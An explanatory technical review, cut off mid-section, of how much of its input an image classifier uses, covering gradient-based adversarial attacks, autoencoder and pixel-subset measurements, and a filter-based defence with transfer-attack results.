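# The input signal an image classifier uses, and its relation to adversarial perturbations and network capacity

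## What does it mean for a classifier to use part of its input?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The network receives the picture as a row of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale image and three for each pixel of a colour image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Networks for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, commonly take in 150,528. One label out of a thousand carries about ten bits of information, so the network discards nearly all the information in the picture.

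An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It can be too faint for a person to notice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could make the ImageNet network Inception v3 mislabel images.

An adversarial perturbation may change the part of an image that the network relies on or the part it discards. In 2018 a group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) formally defined the part the network relies on and called it the useful input signal. The group then asked how adversarial perturbations relate to this signal, and how both relate to capacity, meaning how much a network can represent. Researchers measure capacity by parameter count, network width or depth, or the dimension of an internal representation,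 and these measures can rank the same networks differently.

### Scores, gradients and attacks

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The input gradient has one entry per input value, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss, or one class score, changes as that value changes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, can also compute this gradient with little computation.

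The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels, the $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Shifting 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each also has size 1 under $L_2$, but only 0.01 under $L_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

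Three attacks recur in this literature. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Every input value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss $L$. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead took many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no value ended up more than $\epsilon$ from its original. Repeated gradient steps of this kind are also called projected gradient descent.

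The remaining attack instead searches for the smallest change that succeeds. An early version minimised $c \cdot \|x - x'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_t(x')$, where the loss falls as the network moves towards a chosen wrong label $t$. It adjusted $c$ to make the distance as small as possible. Carlini and Wagner compared objective functions for this search. Against undefended networks, their versions needed less distortion than earlier attacks in every comparison.

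Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack within the budget. A measured value is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack may exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and a robust accuracy of 0%. The usual countermeasure is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed inputs generated afresh against its current state. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

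$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation fits the network's parameters $\theta$ to the attacked inputs. An attacker without access to a network can often fool it with a perturbation made for another network, which is called transfer.

### The useful input signal

The DFKI definition uses two more terms, autoencoder and mutual information. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that reconstructs it. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and its normalised form ranges from 0 to 1.

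Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, write $\tilde{x}_f$ for the portion of the input $x$ that a classifier $f$ effectively uses, and set two conditions:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}_f) \quad \text{and} \quad I(x, \tilde{x}_f) < I(x, x)$$

Here $I$ is a measure of information such as normalised mutual information. The used part must yield the same label as the whole image but carry less information. In the later conference version, Folz and colleagues strengthened the second condition by requiring $I(x, \tilde{x}_f)$ to be far below 1.

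More than one part of an image can meet these conditions. The whole image always does, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) points out for the related problem of finding sufficient sets of features, so work on that problem also requires the set to be minimal. Minimal can mean either that no member can be removed from the set or that no smaller sufficient set exists. The difficulty is clear in photographs with several copies of the same object. In a basket of strawberries, each berry influences the score, but the search for the fewest sufficient pixels in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) selects only one berry or a few. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects several minimal sets of regions for a single image, each of which keeps at least 90% of the original score. The answer also depends on what replaces the missing pixels, which may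 be a blur or, as in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), a fixed baseline value.

Keeping the label is also a weak condition. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a photograph that a ResNet-50, another common ImageNet network, labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. A very small set of its pixels kept the label, but with confidence 0.04, and matching the original confidence required 82% of the image. In another example, a few pixels were enough for the label "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a newt.

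The two formulas also admit images that are not part of $x$. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. Such an image can have the same label as a cat photograph while sharing almost none of its information. Only the words "portion of the signal" rule it out. In practice, Folz and colleagues take $\tilde{x}_f$ to be the output of an autoencoder whose decoder they fine-tune to suit the fixed classifier, a method from *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (Palacio, Folz and colleagues, 2018). The useful signal therefore always depends on how it is extracted.

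Both conditions are also limited to ordinary, clean inputs, and this is the important limit for adversarial perturbations. Even if a classifier gives the same answer on $x$ and $\tilde{x}_f$ for every natural photograph, we cannot infer its answer on the perturbed input $x + \delta$.

### What "outside the signal" can mean

Someone who places a perturbation outside the useful signal may have any of three questions in mind.

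- **Response:** does the network's output change when the input moves in that direction? A lack of response to a given change is called invariance.
- **Usefulness:** does what the network reads along that direction help it to classify ordinary images?
- **Natural variation:** do ordinary images differ from one another along it? A perturbation that moves an input away from the set that natural data occupy is an off-manifold perturbation.

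The question of response has a nearly trivial answer. For a small change $\delta$, each class score $z_c$ obeys

$$z_c(x + \delta) \approx z_c(x) + \nabla z_c(x) \cdot \delta$$

If a perturbation $\delta$ is orthogonal to every class-score gradient, all the dot products are zero, so to first order no score changes and the predicted class stays the same. Any perturbation that changes the predicted class must therefore, to first order, have a component along at least one of these gradients. In this sense every adversarial perturbation is inside the signal, but this is true for every network and so is not very informative.

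The 2018 argument for "inside" depends on this sense. Folz and colleagues reason that attacks compute perturbations from gradients, that gradients can only correspond to parts of the signal that the model uses, and that $x$ and $\tilde{x}_f$ therefore have the same adversarial perturbations. The second step follows if "uses" means "responds to", but not under their definition, in which the model uses a part if that part suffices for the label of a clean image.

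The approximation also has limits. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that networks are linear only locally, and Mądry and colleagues found some successful perturbations that pointed against the loss gradient at the starting image. However, experiments in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) suggest that the first-order term dominates in practice. The near-triviality holds in either case, because $\delta$ cannot fool a network whose output stays constant from $x$ to $x + \delta$.

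Only data can show whether part of an input is useful for classification and whether it varies among natural images. A value that is the same in every image cannot help to tell classes apart, but a value that varies may not help either. Overall brightness, for example, varies a great deal between photographs and may be no help in telling cats from dogs. Estimates by Salvatore and colleagues give a sense of how much room there is off the manifold of natural images. They estimate that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class vary in about 10 to 20 effective dimensions, while the inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to that class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. However, their figure of 10 weights each direction by its variance, so it can be low even if images also vary slightly along many other directions.

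### One linear classifier, two kinds of data

A small example separates the questions. Take a classifier with the single score

$$s(x) = x_0 + 0.02 \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} x_i$$

and let it answer "class one" when $s$ is positive and "class two" when it is negative. The coordinate $x_0$ is $+1$ in every image of class one and $-1$ in every image of class two. (To meet the condition on information one can add coordinates with weight zero that vary at random. They play no further part.)

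**Case A.** The 10,000 further coordinates are zero in all data. The score of a class-one image is 1, and deleting the further coordinates changes no prediction. Shifting each of them by $-0.01$ lowers the score by $10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 2$, from 1 to $-1$, which flips the prediction. The network therefore responds to a perturbation along directions in which no natural image varies. These coordinates account for four fifths of the gradient's squared length, so a large share of the gradient does not show that the classifier needs that part of its input.

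A trained classifier could easily end up like this. Gradient descent adjusts each weight of a linear model in proportion to the input value it multiplies. If that value is always zero, the weight stays at its initial value unless a separate penalty shrinks it. Deep networks could also end up like this in other ways, such as through superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

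**Case B.** The classifier is the same, but each further coordinate now carries a little evidence of the class, with a value of $+0.01$ in class one and $-0.01$ in class two. The score of a class-one image is $1 + 2 = 3$. Shifting each further coordinate by $-0.02$ lowers the score by 4, to $-1$, and again flips the answer. Here the attack changes signal that helps classification, replacing the further coordinates' values with those of the other class. Without the attack, these coordinates would keep the answer correct even if $x_0$ had the wrong sign, since $-1 + 2 = 1$. Patterns that predict the class but that a perturbation within the budget can reverse are called non-robust features.

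The 2018 definition handles Case B poorly because two disjoint parts of the input both qualify as the useful signal. Keeping only $x_0$ preserves every label, and so does keeping only the 10,000 further coordinates. Case B also shows that moving off the data manifold is different from moving outside the signal. No natural image combines $x_0 = +1$ with further coordinates of $-0.01$, so the perturbed input is off the manifold, but natural images do vary along the direction of the attack.

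The weights and gradient are identical in the two cases. Nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the classifier alone.

### How tiny changes add up

Both attacks work because linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014. Earlier accounts had attributed this vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. For a weight vector $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $w \cdot \eta$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the most damaging perturbation moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction set by the sign of its weight. With $n$ coordinates and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though the budget stays fixed. Case A has $\epsilon = 0.01$, $m = 0.02$ and $n = 10{,}000$, which gives the shift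 of 2.

Ordinary digital images store 256 levels per colour channel, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255. If Case A had just over 12,750 idle coordinates instead of 10,000, one such step in each would flip the answer. Random noise has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Shifting each of the 10,000 coordinates up or down by 0.01 at random typically moves the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change the attack produces.

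The effect is easy to find in real linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. After one gradient-sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs are normally started with smaller weights, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the damage grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. In the example, going from 10,000 to 40,000 coordinates would halve each weight to 0.01, and the same shift of 0.01 would move the score by 4, which is twice as much as before rather than four times. They proved this growth for common architectures at the start of training and observed that it persisted afterwards, though strong regularisation weakened it.

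More recent measurements show a trend in the same direction. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, shrank the same high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, to vary the number of inputs while keeping the content the same, and attacked a range of architectures at each size. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They also found that image classes fill an exponentially shrinking share of input space as resolution grows. Most proofs that high-dimensional data make adversarial examples inevitable assume otherwise. They leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks.

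## How much of an image does a classifier use, and how is that measured?

Palacio and colleagues introduced the fine-tuned autoencoder to measure how much of an image a classifier uses, and the DFKI group later used it as a defence against adversarial perturbations. The idea is that the retrained decoder keeps only the information the fixed classifier needs.

### Retraining a decoder for a fixed classifier

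The autoencoder, SegNet, was originally built to label the regions of a photograph. Its encoder has the layers of the classifier VGG-16, and its decoder has the same layers in reverse order. The encoder shrinks the image to a grid 32 times smaller on each side, but it also passes the decoder the positions of the largest values from each pooling step. These positions allow SegNet to reconstruct images accurately down to the pixel.

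Palacio and colleagues first trained SegNet to reconstruct about 92 million photographs from Flickr. The squared error settled at a low value before any photograph was used twice.

They then fed the reconstruction, instead of the photograph, to a frozen classifier already trained on ImageNet. The classification loss was backpropagated through the classifier and the reconstruction's pixels to update the decoder's weights, which worked better than also updating the encoder. This loss depends on how well the classifier predicts the label, not on whether the reconstruction resembles the photograph, so training preserves detail that helps the classifier and can discard other detail.

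They did this for five classifiers, all from 2015 or earlier. AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 were each among the best when they appeared. For a lower bound, they adapted LeNet-5, a small network, to larger pictures. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images that each network labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Original images | Plain autoencoder | Fine-tuned autoencoder |
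|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32.30% | 31.08% | 34.85% |
| AlexNet | 54.96% | 51.89% | 56.13% |
| VGG-16 | 71.35% | 67.59% | 71.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02% | 71.19% | 74.94% |
| Inception v3 | 77.12% | 74.42% | 76.71% |

The plain reconstructions differ very little from the photographs, yet each of the five classifiers lost between 1.2 and 3.8 percentage points of accuracy on them. All five therefore depend on some detail that contributes little to the squared error. This is the experiment's most secure result. Fine-tuning more than made up the loss for four networks and recovered most of it for Inception v3.

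The retrained decoders also changed how the pictures looked. The decoder for VGG-16 changed them least. The decoders for AlexNet and ResNet-50 added a regular checkerboard pattern across the whole picture, and AlexNet's also added a pink hue. Inception's decoder removed blues and left a yellow-brown tint.

### Swapping reconstructions between networks

If each decoder keeps the signal its own classifier uses, then another classifier's accuracy on that decoder's reconstructions might show how much the two classifiers' signals overlap. Palacio and colleagues tested every combination of decoder and classifier. In the table below, each row is a decoder and each column is the network that classified its reconstructions.

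| Decoder tuned for | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 34.84% | 30.77% | 4.16% | 47.30% | 43.52% |
| AlexNet | 2.11% | 56.13% | 0.97% | 9.25% | 53.75% |
| VGG-16 | 29.29% | 53.62% | 71.63% | 73.00% | 74.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.63% | 49.72% | 7.10% | 74.94% | 72.49% |
| Inception v3 | 18.29% | 30.24% | 45.55% | 45.40% | 76.71% |

The results are strikingly lopsided. ResNet-50 does almost as well on VGG-16's reconstructions as on its own, but VGG-16 fails on nearly everything tuned for ResNet-50. To compare pairs, Palacio and colleagues divided each accuracy by that of the weaker network in the pair, and called the result the relative rate of change:

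$$\mathrm{RRC}(A_i \circ j) = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(A_i \circ j)}{\min(\mathrm{acc}(i), \mathrm{acc}(j))}$$

Here $A_i \circ j$ means that classifier $j$ receives reconstructions tuned for classifier $i$, and $\mathrm{acc}(i)$ is the accuracy of $i$ on its own reconstructions. The ratio is 73.00/71.63, or 1.02, for ResNet-50 on VGG-16's reconstructions, and 7.10/71.63, or 0.10, for VGG-16 on ResNet-50's. A ratio near 1 is taken as a sign that $j$ uses at least the signal that the weaker network uses. For thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, this reading arranged the five networks in a single chain, and only the position of Inception's decoder depended on the threshold.

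The normalised mutual information between photographs and their reconstructions gave a similar ranking. VGG-16's decoder preserved the most information, followed by the decoders for Inception v3, LeNet-5, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. This order follows neither accuracy nor network size. LeNet-5 is the least accurate network but comes third. VGG-16 has the most parameters and comes first, but AlexNet has the second most and comes last. The rank correlation between this order and accuracy is only 0.3, although five networks are too few to rule out a real link.

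### Where the 10% comes from

Palacio and colleagues concluded that a strong classifier such as ResNet can use 10% of its input or less, and that this might be why small changes to an image can alter the prediction. The figure appears to be based on the ratio of 0.10 for VGG-16 on ResNet-50's reconstructions, which is one accuracy divided by another, not a share of pixels or bits. The ratio can exceed 1, as it does for ResNet-50 on the reconstructions tuned for LeNet-5 (1.36), so it can't be the fraction of the signal that a network uses.

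ResNet-50's reconstructions must still contain most of the evidence for the correct class, despite VGG-16's low accuracy on them, because Inception v3 labelled 72.49% of them correctly and AlexNet 49.72%. VGG-16 may fail because of the reconstructions' checkerboard pattern, which ordinary photographs do not contain.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept a random 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture and set the others to zero. An Inception v3 trained on ordinary photographs labelled 0.75% of these pictures correctly, while new copies trained on such pictures from the start reached 64.53%. A network can therefore fail almost completely on pictures unlike those it trained on, even when they contain plenty of evidence for the correct label.

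Accuracy rose after fine-tuning for four of the five networks, which is a further problem for the method. If the decoder only removed what the classifier ignores, accuracy should not change. A reading note on the Vitalab site (2018) attributes most of the gain in accuracy to the autoencoder's additional parameters.

In one sense the decoder cannot add evidence. The autoencoder computes its output from the photograph alone, so the output cannot carry more information about the class, in Shannon's sense, than the photograph did. However, a fixed classifier extracts only some of that information, and a decoder can put the rest into a form that the classifier reads more easily. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) works with a quantity that allows for this, called V-information:

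$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_V$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains for the best predictor in a limited family $V$. Processing an image can raise its V-information but not its Shannon information.

There is evidence that training on a recognition loss has this effect. *Exploring Simple and Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing* (2019) trained networks for tasks such as removing noise so that their output would also be easy to classify. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, or 20% in relative terms, with little loss of image quality, and much of the gain carried over to other classifier architectures. Similarly, when Palacio and colleagues' photographs were corrupted with random noise, classifiers did better on the fine-tuned decoders' reconstructions than on the noisy originals at every noise level, but did worse on the plain autoencoder's. The fine-tuned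 decoder therefore does part of the recognition, and the accuracies measure the decoder and classifier together.

Mutual information does not solve the problem either. The plain autoencoder preserves more of it than any fine-tuned version, yet every classifier does worse on its reconstructions. Some changes that lower mutual information may also be unrelated to what a classifier ignores. An exactly reversible colour shift would lose no information in theory. But the decoders for ResNet-50 and Inception v3 also narrowed the brightness range, which can merge neighbouring levels, and a checkerboard pattern gives different values to pixels that were equal. Testing whether the classifier ignores the lost detail would require restoring it and checking whether the predictions change.

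The checkerboard also affected a second comparison, between reconstructions of two unrelated photographs. These should have little in common, but those tuned for AlexNet or ResNet-50 shared a comparatively large amount of information because the same pattern covered both. The useful signal must by definition be a portion of the photograph, and this pattern comes from the decoder. The method therefore produces images that suffice for a given classifier, but it cannot measure what percentage of the input that classifier uses.

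### Counting pixels

Carter and colleagues avoided the decoder and counted original pixels. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average over all images. The search starts from the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal costs the least confidence. When no pixels remain, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. For one ImageNet picture this would take about 4 billion runs of the network, so there Carter and colleagues used gradients to select 100 pixels at a time.

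On CIFAR-10, with a confidence threshold of 99%, the subsets averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image for three different networks, or about 22 to 26 pixels out of 1,024. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the pixels lay outside the object. In a picture labelled "pizza", they traced the plate and the table behind it.

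Four volunteers correctly labelled 19.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures that retained only 5% of their pixels (guessing would give 10%). Networks that selected their own 5% of pixels lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy compared with whole images.

These percentages depend on the network's confidence, and networks are often overconfident. When Carter and colleagues corrected for overconfidence in a ResNet-18, its average subset on CIFAR-10 grew from 2.53% to 3.54% of the image. The subsets are also specific to one set of weights. One ResNet-18 labelled 94.8% of its own 5% subsets correctly, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. A perturbation might therefore change pixels in one network's subset but none in another's.

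Carter and colleagues argue that the pixel subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, since new networks trained only on 5% subsets reached nearly full accuracy on the matching test subsets. That accuracy appears to be at least partly an artefact. In their experiments, a ResNet-20 reached 92.5% when trained on whole CIFAR-10 images and 94.9% when trained and tested on subsets selected by a ResNet-18, which is almost exactly the ResNet-18's own accuracy. VGG-16 also reached 94.9% on the ResNet-18's subsets, but only 92.5% on subsets from a ResNet-20. Accuracy followed the network that selected the pixels, so the selection itself probably encodes that network's prediction.

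This can happen because a mask's shape can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained classifier can learn to infer the class from the positions of the missing pixels. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) gives an extreme example, in which four solid rectangles were added to pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and a model was trained to mask the pictures and classify what remained. The model reached about 99% accuracy, although its masks often hid the digit completely and encoded the label in the choice of rectangles left visible.

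Mask shape can also affect networks that haven't been retrained. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) covered the objects in photographs with black or grey patches of the same shape. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less than it did with a masking method that relies less on shape.

Choosing pixels at random cannot leak the class in this way. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times that of guessing. A sparse set of pixels therefore contains evidence about the class, though much less than the retraining results suggest.

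### The search affects the answer

More recently, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* applied the pixel count to larger and newer networks, covering 15 ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images. The method masks blocks of an image, divides the important blocks into smaller ones, and ranks the pixels by their influence. It then adds pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label again, regardless of confidence.

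Three Inception models needed 23% to 25% of the image on average, and three versions of ResNet-152 needed 13% to 14%. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, needed 10% to 16%. EVA, a larger transformer design, and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, needed only 5% to 8%. The pixel sets also overlapped little. Dice scores between the best models of the five architectures were 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

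The paper suggests that very small pixel sets may be a sign of overfitting, but it also offers a simpler explanation. A network that keeps its label when only 5% of the pixels remain has to handle images that are almost entirely blank. The percentage may therefore depend as much on the network's tolerance of blank areas as on how much of a normal photograph it uses.

The results of the two pixel-counting studies differ in ways that show how much they depend on the search method. Inception v3 needed 24% of the picture in the 2025 study, which accepted any confidence, but only 9% in the work of Carter and colleagues, which required 90% confidence, even though a stricter condition should need more pixels. Part of the gap may come from the choice of pictures, since Carter and colleagues included only those that the network already classified with at least 90% confidence. However, neither search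 is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set of pixels. The results also differ for misclassified pictures, which had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones in the CIFAR-10 experiments but slightly larger ones in the 2025 study.

Carter and colleagues' ImageNet results, which are measured in pixels, don't support the claim that ResNet generally needs only a tenth of the image. When they kept the 10% of pixels that their search ranked highest for ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 76.13% to 45.14%, and with 20% it was still only 68.35%. A better search might find smaller sets of pixels that preserve its accuracy. Inception v3 fell only from 77.21% to 73.87% with its highest-ranked 10%, but its input is larger, so 10% is about 8,900 pixels, compared with about 5,000 for ResNet-50.

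Any such count also treats each pixel as either used or unused, but Kelly and Chockler identify a third group, adjustment pixels. These belong to neither the sufficient set nor the necessary set, but the network cannot reproduce its original confidence without them. A perturbation confined to them could still change the class scores.

The amount of an image that a classifier uses could also be measured in bits. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) notes that a photograph may take about 1 MB to store, while a detailed caption of about 1 kB is typically enough to classify it. The paper derives how many bits suffice for every task whose answer stays the same under chosen changes, such as shifts in brightness. This number is a property of the tasks, and a particular network may use far more of the image than its task requires.

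### Reading the image back from inside the network

Another group of measures estimates how much of the image a network's internal values still contain. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, froze a series of image encoders and trained a separate network for each one to rebuild photographs from its final features. Training rewarded these networks for matching the original photograph, not for making it easier to classify.

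The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also trained on captioning and on predicting hidden parts of images. Photographs rebuilt from SigLIP2's output were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested. At the lowest resolution, both encoders output 150,528 numbers, as many as they take in, so limited output size cannot explain the difference. The training task seems to affect how much of an image an encoder retains, though SigLIP2 also learned from text in more languages.

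Networks that rebuild whole images have a weakness, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They can fill gaps with what they have learned about photographs in general, and the result mixes the effects of every layer. Spiridonov and colleagues instead took one convolutional layer at a time and asked how well a linear decoder could recover the small patches that the layer reads from the values that it outputs. They scored this as

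$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X, \hat{X})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $X$ is the patch, $\hat{X}$ is its reconstruction and MSE is the mean squared error. A score of 1 means that the decoder recovers all the variance.

They tested nine ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In these three, the score was about 1.0 at the first layer and between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last layer with filters wider than one pixel. The first layer therefore preserves nearly all the variance in the image, and most of the loss happens in later layers. Faint detail contributes little to variance, though, so the first layer could lose some of it without much effect on the score. The later scores are lower bounds, because more powerful decoders recovered more wherever a layer compressed its input.

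Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones. If training taught a network to discard irrelevant parts of the image, trained layers should retain clearly less than random ones. Averaged over layers, the trained AlexNet scored 0.103 lower than the random version, but the difference was only 0.029 for VGG-16 and 0.003 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 difference is small because opposing effects cancel out. Copying only the directions of the trained weights into a random layer raised the score by 0.035, while copying only their relative strengths lowered it by about 0.02, as did copying only how often each unit was active.

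The number of independent directions in which the patches vary, compared with the number of output channels, predicted the score better. That depends on the layer's design and the data it receives. A layer with random weights therefore retains about as much of its input as a trained layer of ResNet-50, even though it has learned nothing about the classes. So the amount of an image that can be recovered from a network is a poor guide to how much of the image the network uses.

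## Do adversarial perturbations survive when an image is reduced to the useful signal?

If an adversarial perturbation lies outside the useful signal, a filter that passes only that signal should remove the perturbation. Folz and colleagues built such a filter, the Structure-to-Signal autoencoder, from the fine-tuned autoencoder of Palacio and colleagues. It reconstructs every image, clean or attacked, and the unchanged classifier receives only the reconstruction. Folz and colleagues presented a revised version of their 2018 preprint at a computer vision conference in March 2020.

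Defences of this type use a filter meant to remove the perturbation and keep what the classifier needs. This looked feasible because classifiers were claimed to use only a small fraction of their input, which would leave plenty to discard. But according to the preprint, an image and its useful signal also have the same adversarial perturbations. If so, a filter that keeps the useful signal also keeps the perturbations, and any protection must come from something else. Folz and colleagues expected it to come from the gradients that an attacker obtains through the filter.

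### Gradients read through a class-blind encoder

An attacker who knows about the filter $A$ backpropagates the classification loss through the classifier $f$, then the decoder, then the encoder. Fine-tuning changed only the decoder, so the encoder was never trained with labels. Folz and colleagues therefore expect the gradient at the input to reflect edges and other image structure rather than class. An attack that follows this gradient would worsen the reconstruction without misleading the classifier.

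The chain rule makes this argument doubtful:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(A(x))\big) = J_A(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=A(x)}$$

The matrix $J_A(x)$ describes how each output pixel of the filter responds to each input pixel. The other factor is the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction, which depends on the class. The encoder's training affects only where that gradient is taken and how $J_A$ transforms it. The product is still the direction in which the whole system's classification loss rises fastest for a very small step, whatever the encoder has learned. The encoder can make this direction unreliable for larger steps, but that does not by itself remove class information from it.

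Folz and colleagues tested their expectation by comparing maps of gradient magnitude using structural similarity, an index of how well the local patterns in two pictures match (1 means identical). Averaged over the ImageNet validation set, the similarity between the maps for ResNet-50 alone and ResNet-50 behind the filter was 0.17. Between the variants that included an autoencoder, with or without the classifier, the similarity was at least 0.32. They also compared the gradients for the correct label with those for a randomly chosen wrong one. The similarity was 0.34 for the bare classifier and 0.50 for the filtered one, so the label had less influence on the gradient behind the filter.

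The filter clearly changes the gradient a great deal, but the evidence that it removes class information is much weaker. At a similarity of 0.50, the label still changes the map considerably. The plain autoencoder, before any tuning to a classifier, gave almost the same values (0.18 and 0.47), so the tuning can explain little of the change. The maps also contain only magnitudes, so the comparison omits the signs of the gradient, which are the only part of it that the single-step and repeated-step attacks use.

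### Attacking one system and testing another

In the more informative experiments, Folz and colleagues computed a perturbation on one system and tested it on another. They used the fast gradient sign method, its repeated-step version, and Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest successful change. At its smallest setting, the repeated-step attack took ten steps of half a brightness level each, on a scale of 0 to 255, so no pixel value changed by more than 5 levels.

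Without an attack, ResNet-50 labelled 76.03% of the original images correctly, 75.00% after they passed through the tuned filter and 72.07% after the plain autoencoder. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under each attack at that attack's smallest setting. These settings differ in size, so accuracy can't be compared across columns.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | Single step | Repeated steps | Smallest change |
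|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier | Bare classifier | 23.49% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Classifier with tuned filter | Same system | 73.35% | 62.05% | 36.66% |
| Bare classifier | Classifier with tuned filter | 54.46% | 2.65% | 53.83% |
| Classifier with tuned filter | Bare classifier | 75.71% | 72.31% | 71.15% |
| Classifier with plain autoencoder | Same system | 68.75% | 45.11% | 20.26% |
| Bare classifier | Classifier with plain autoencoder | 47.90% | 0.73% | not tested |

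The results for mixed pairs come from tables in the preprint's appendix, where the column headings for the source and target networks appear to be swapped. As printed, AlexNet would label 76.31% of images correctly under an attack computed on Inception v3, but only 56.48% of clean images. Exchanging the headings removes this anomaly and makes the numbers consistent with the preprint's main text, so the table above uses the exchanged headings.

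The repeated-step perturbation survives the filter. When it is computed on the classifier alone, the classifier correctly labels 0.10% of the perturbed images without the filter and 2.65% with it. With the filter, AlexNet and VGG-16 each label less than 1% correctly. Inception v3 labels 23.14% correctly, which falls to 10.72% when the attack's step size is doubled.

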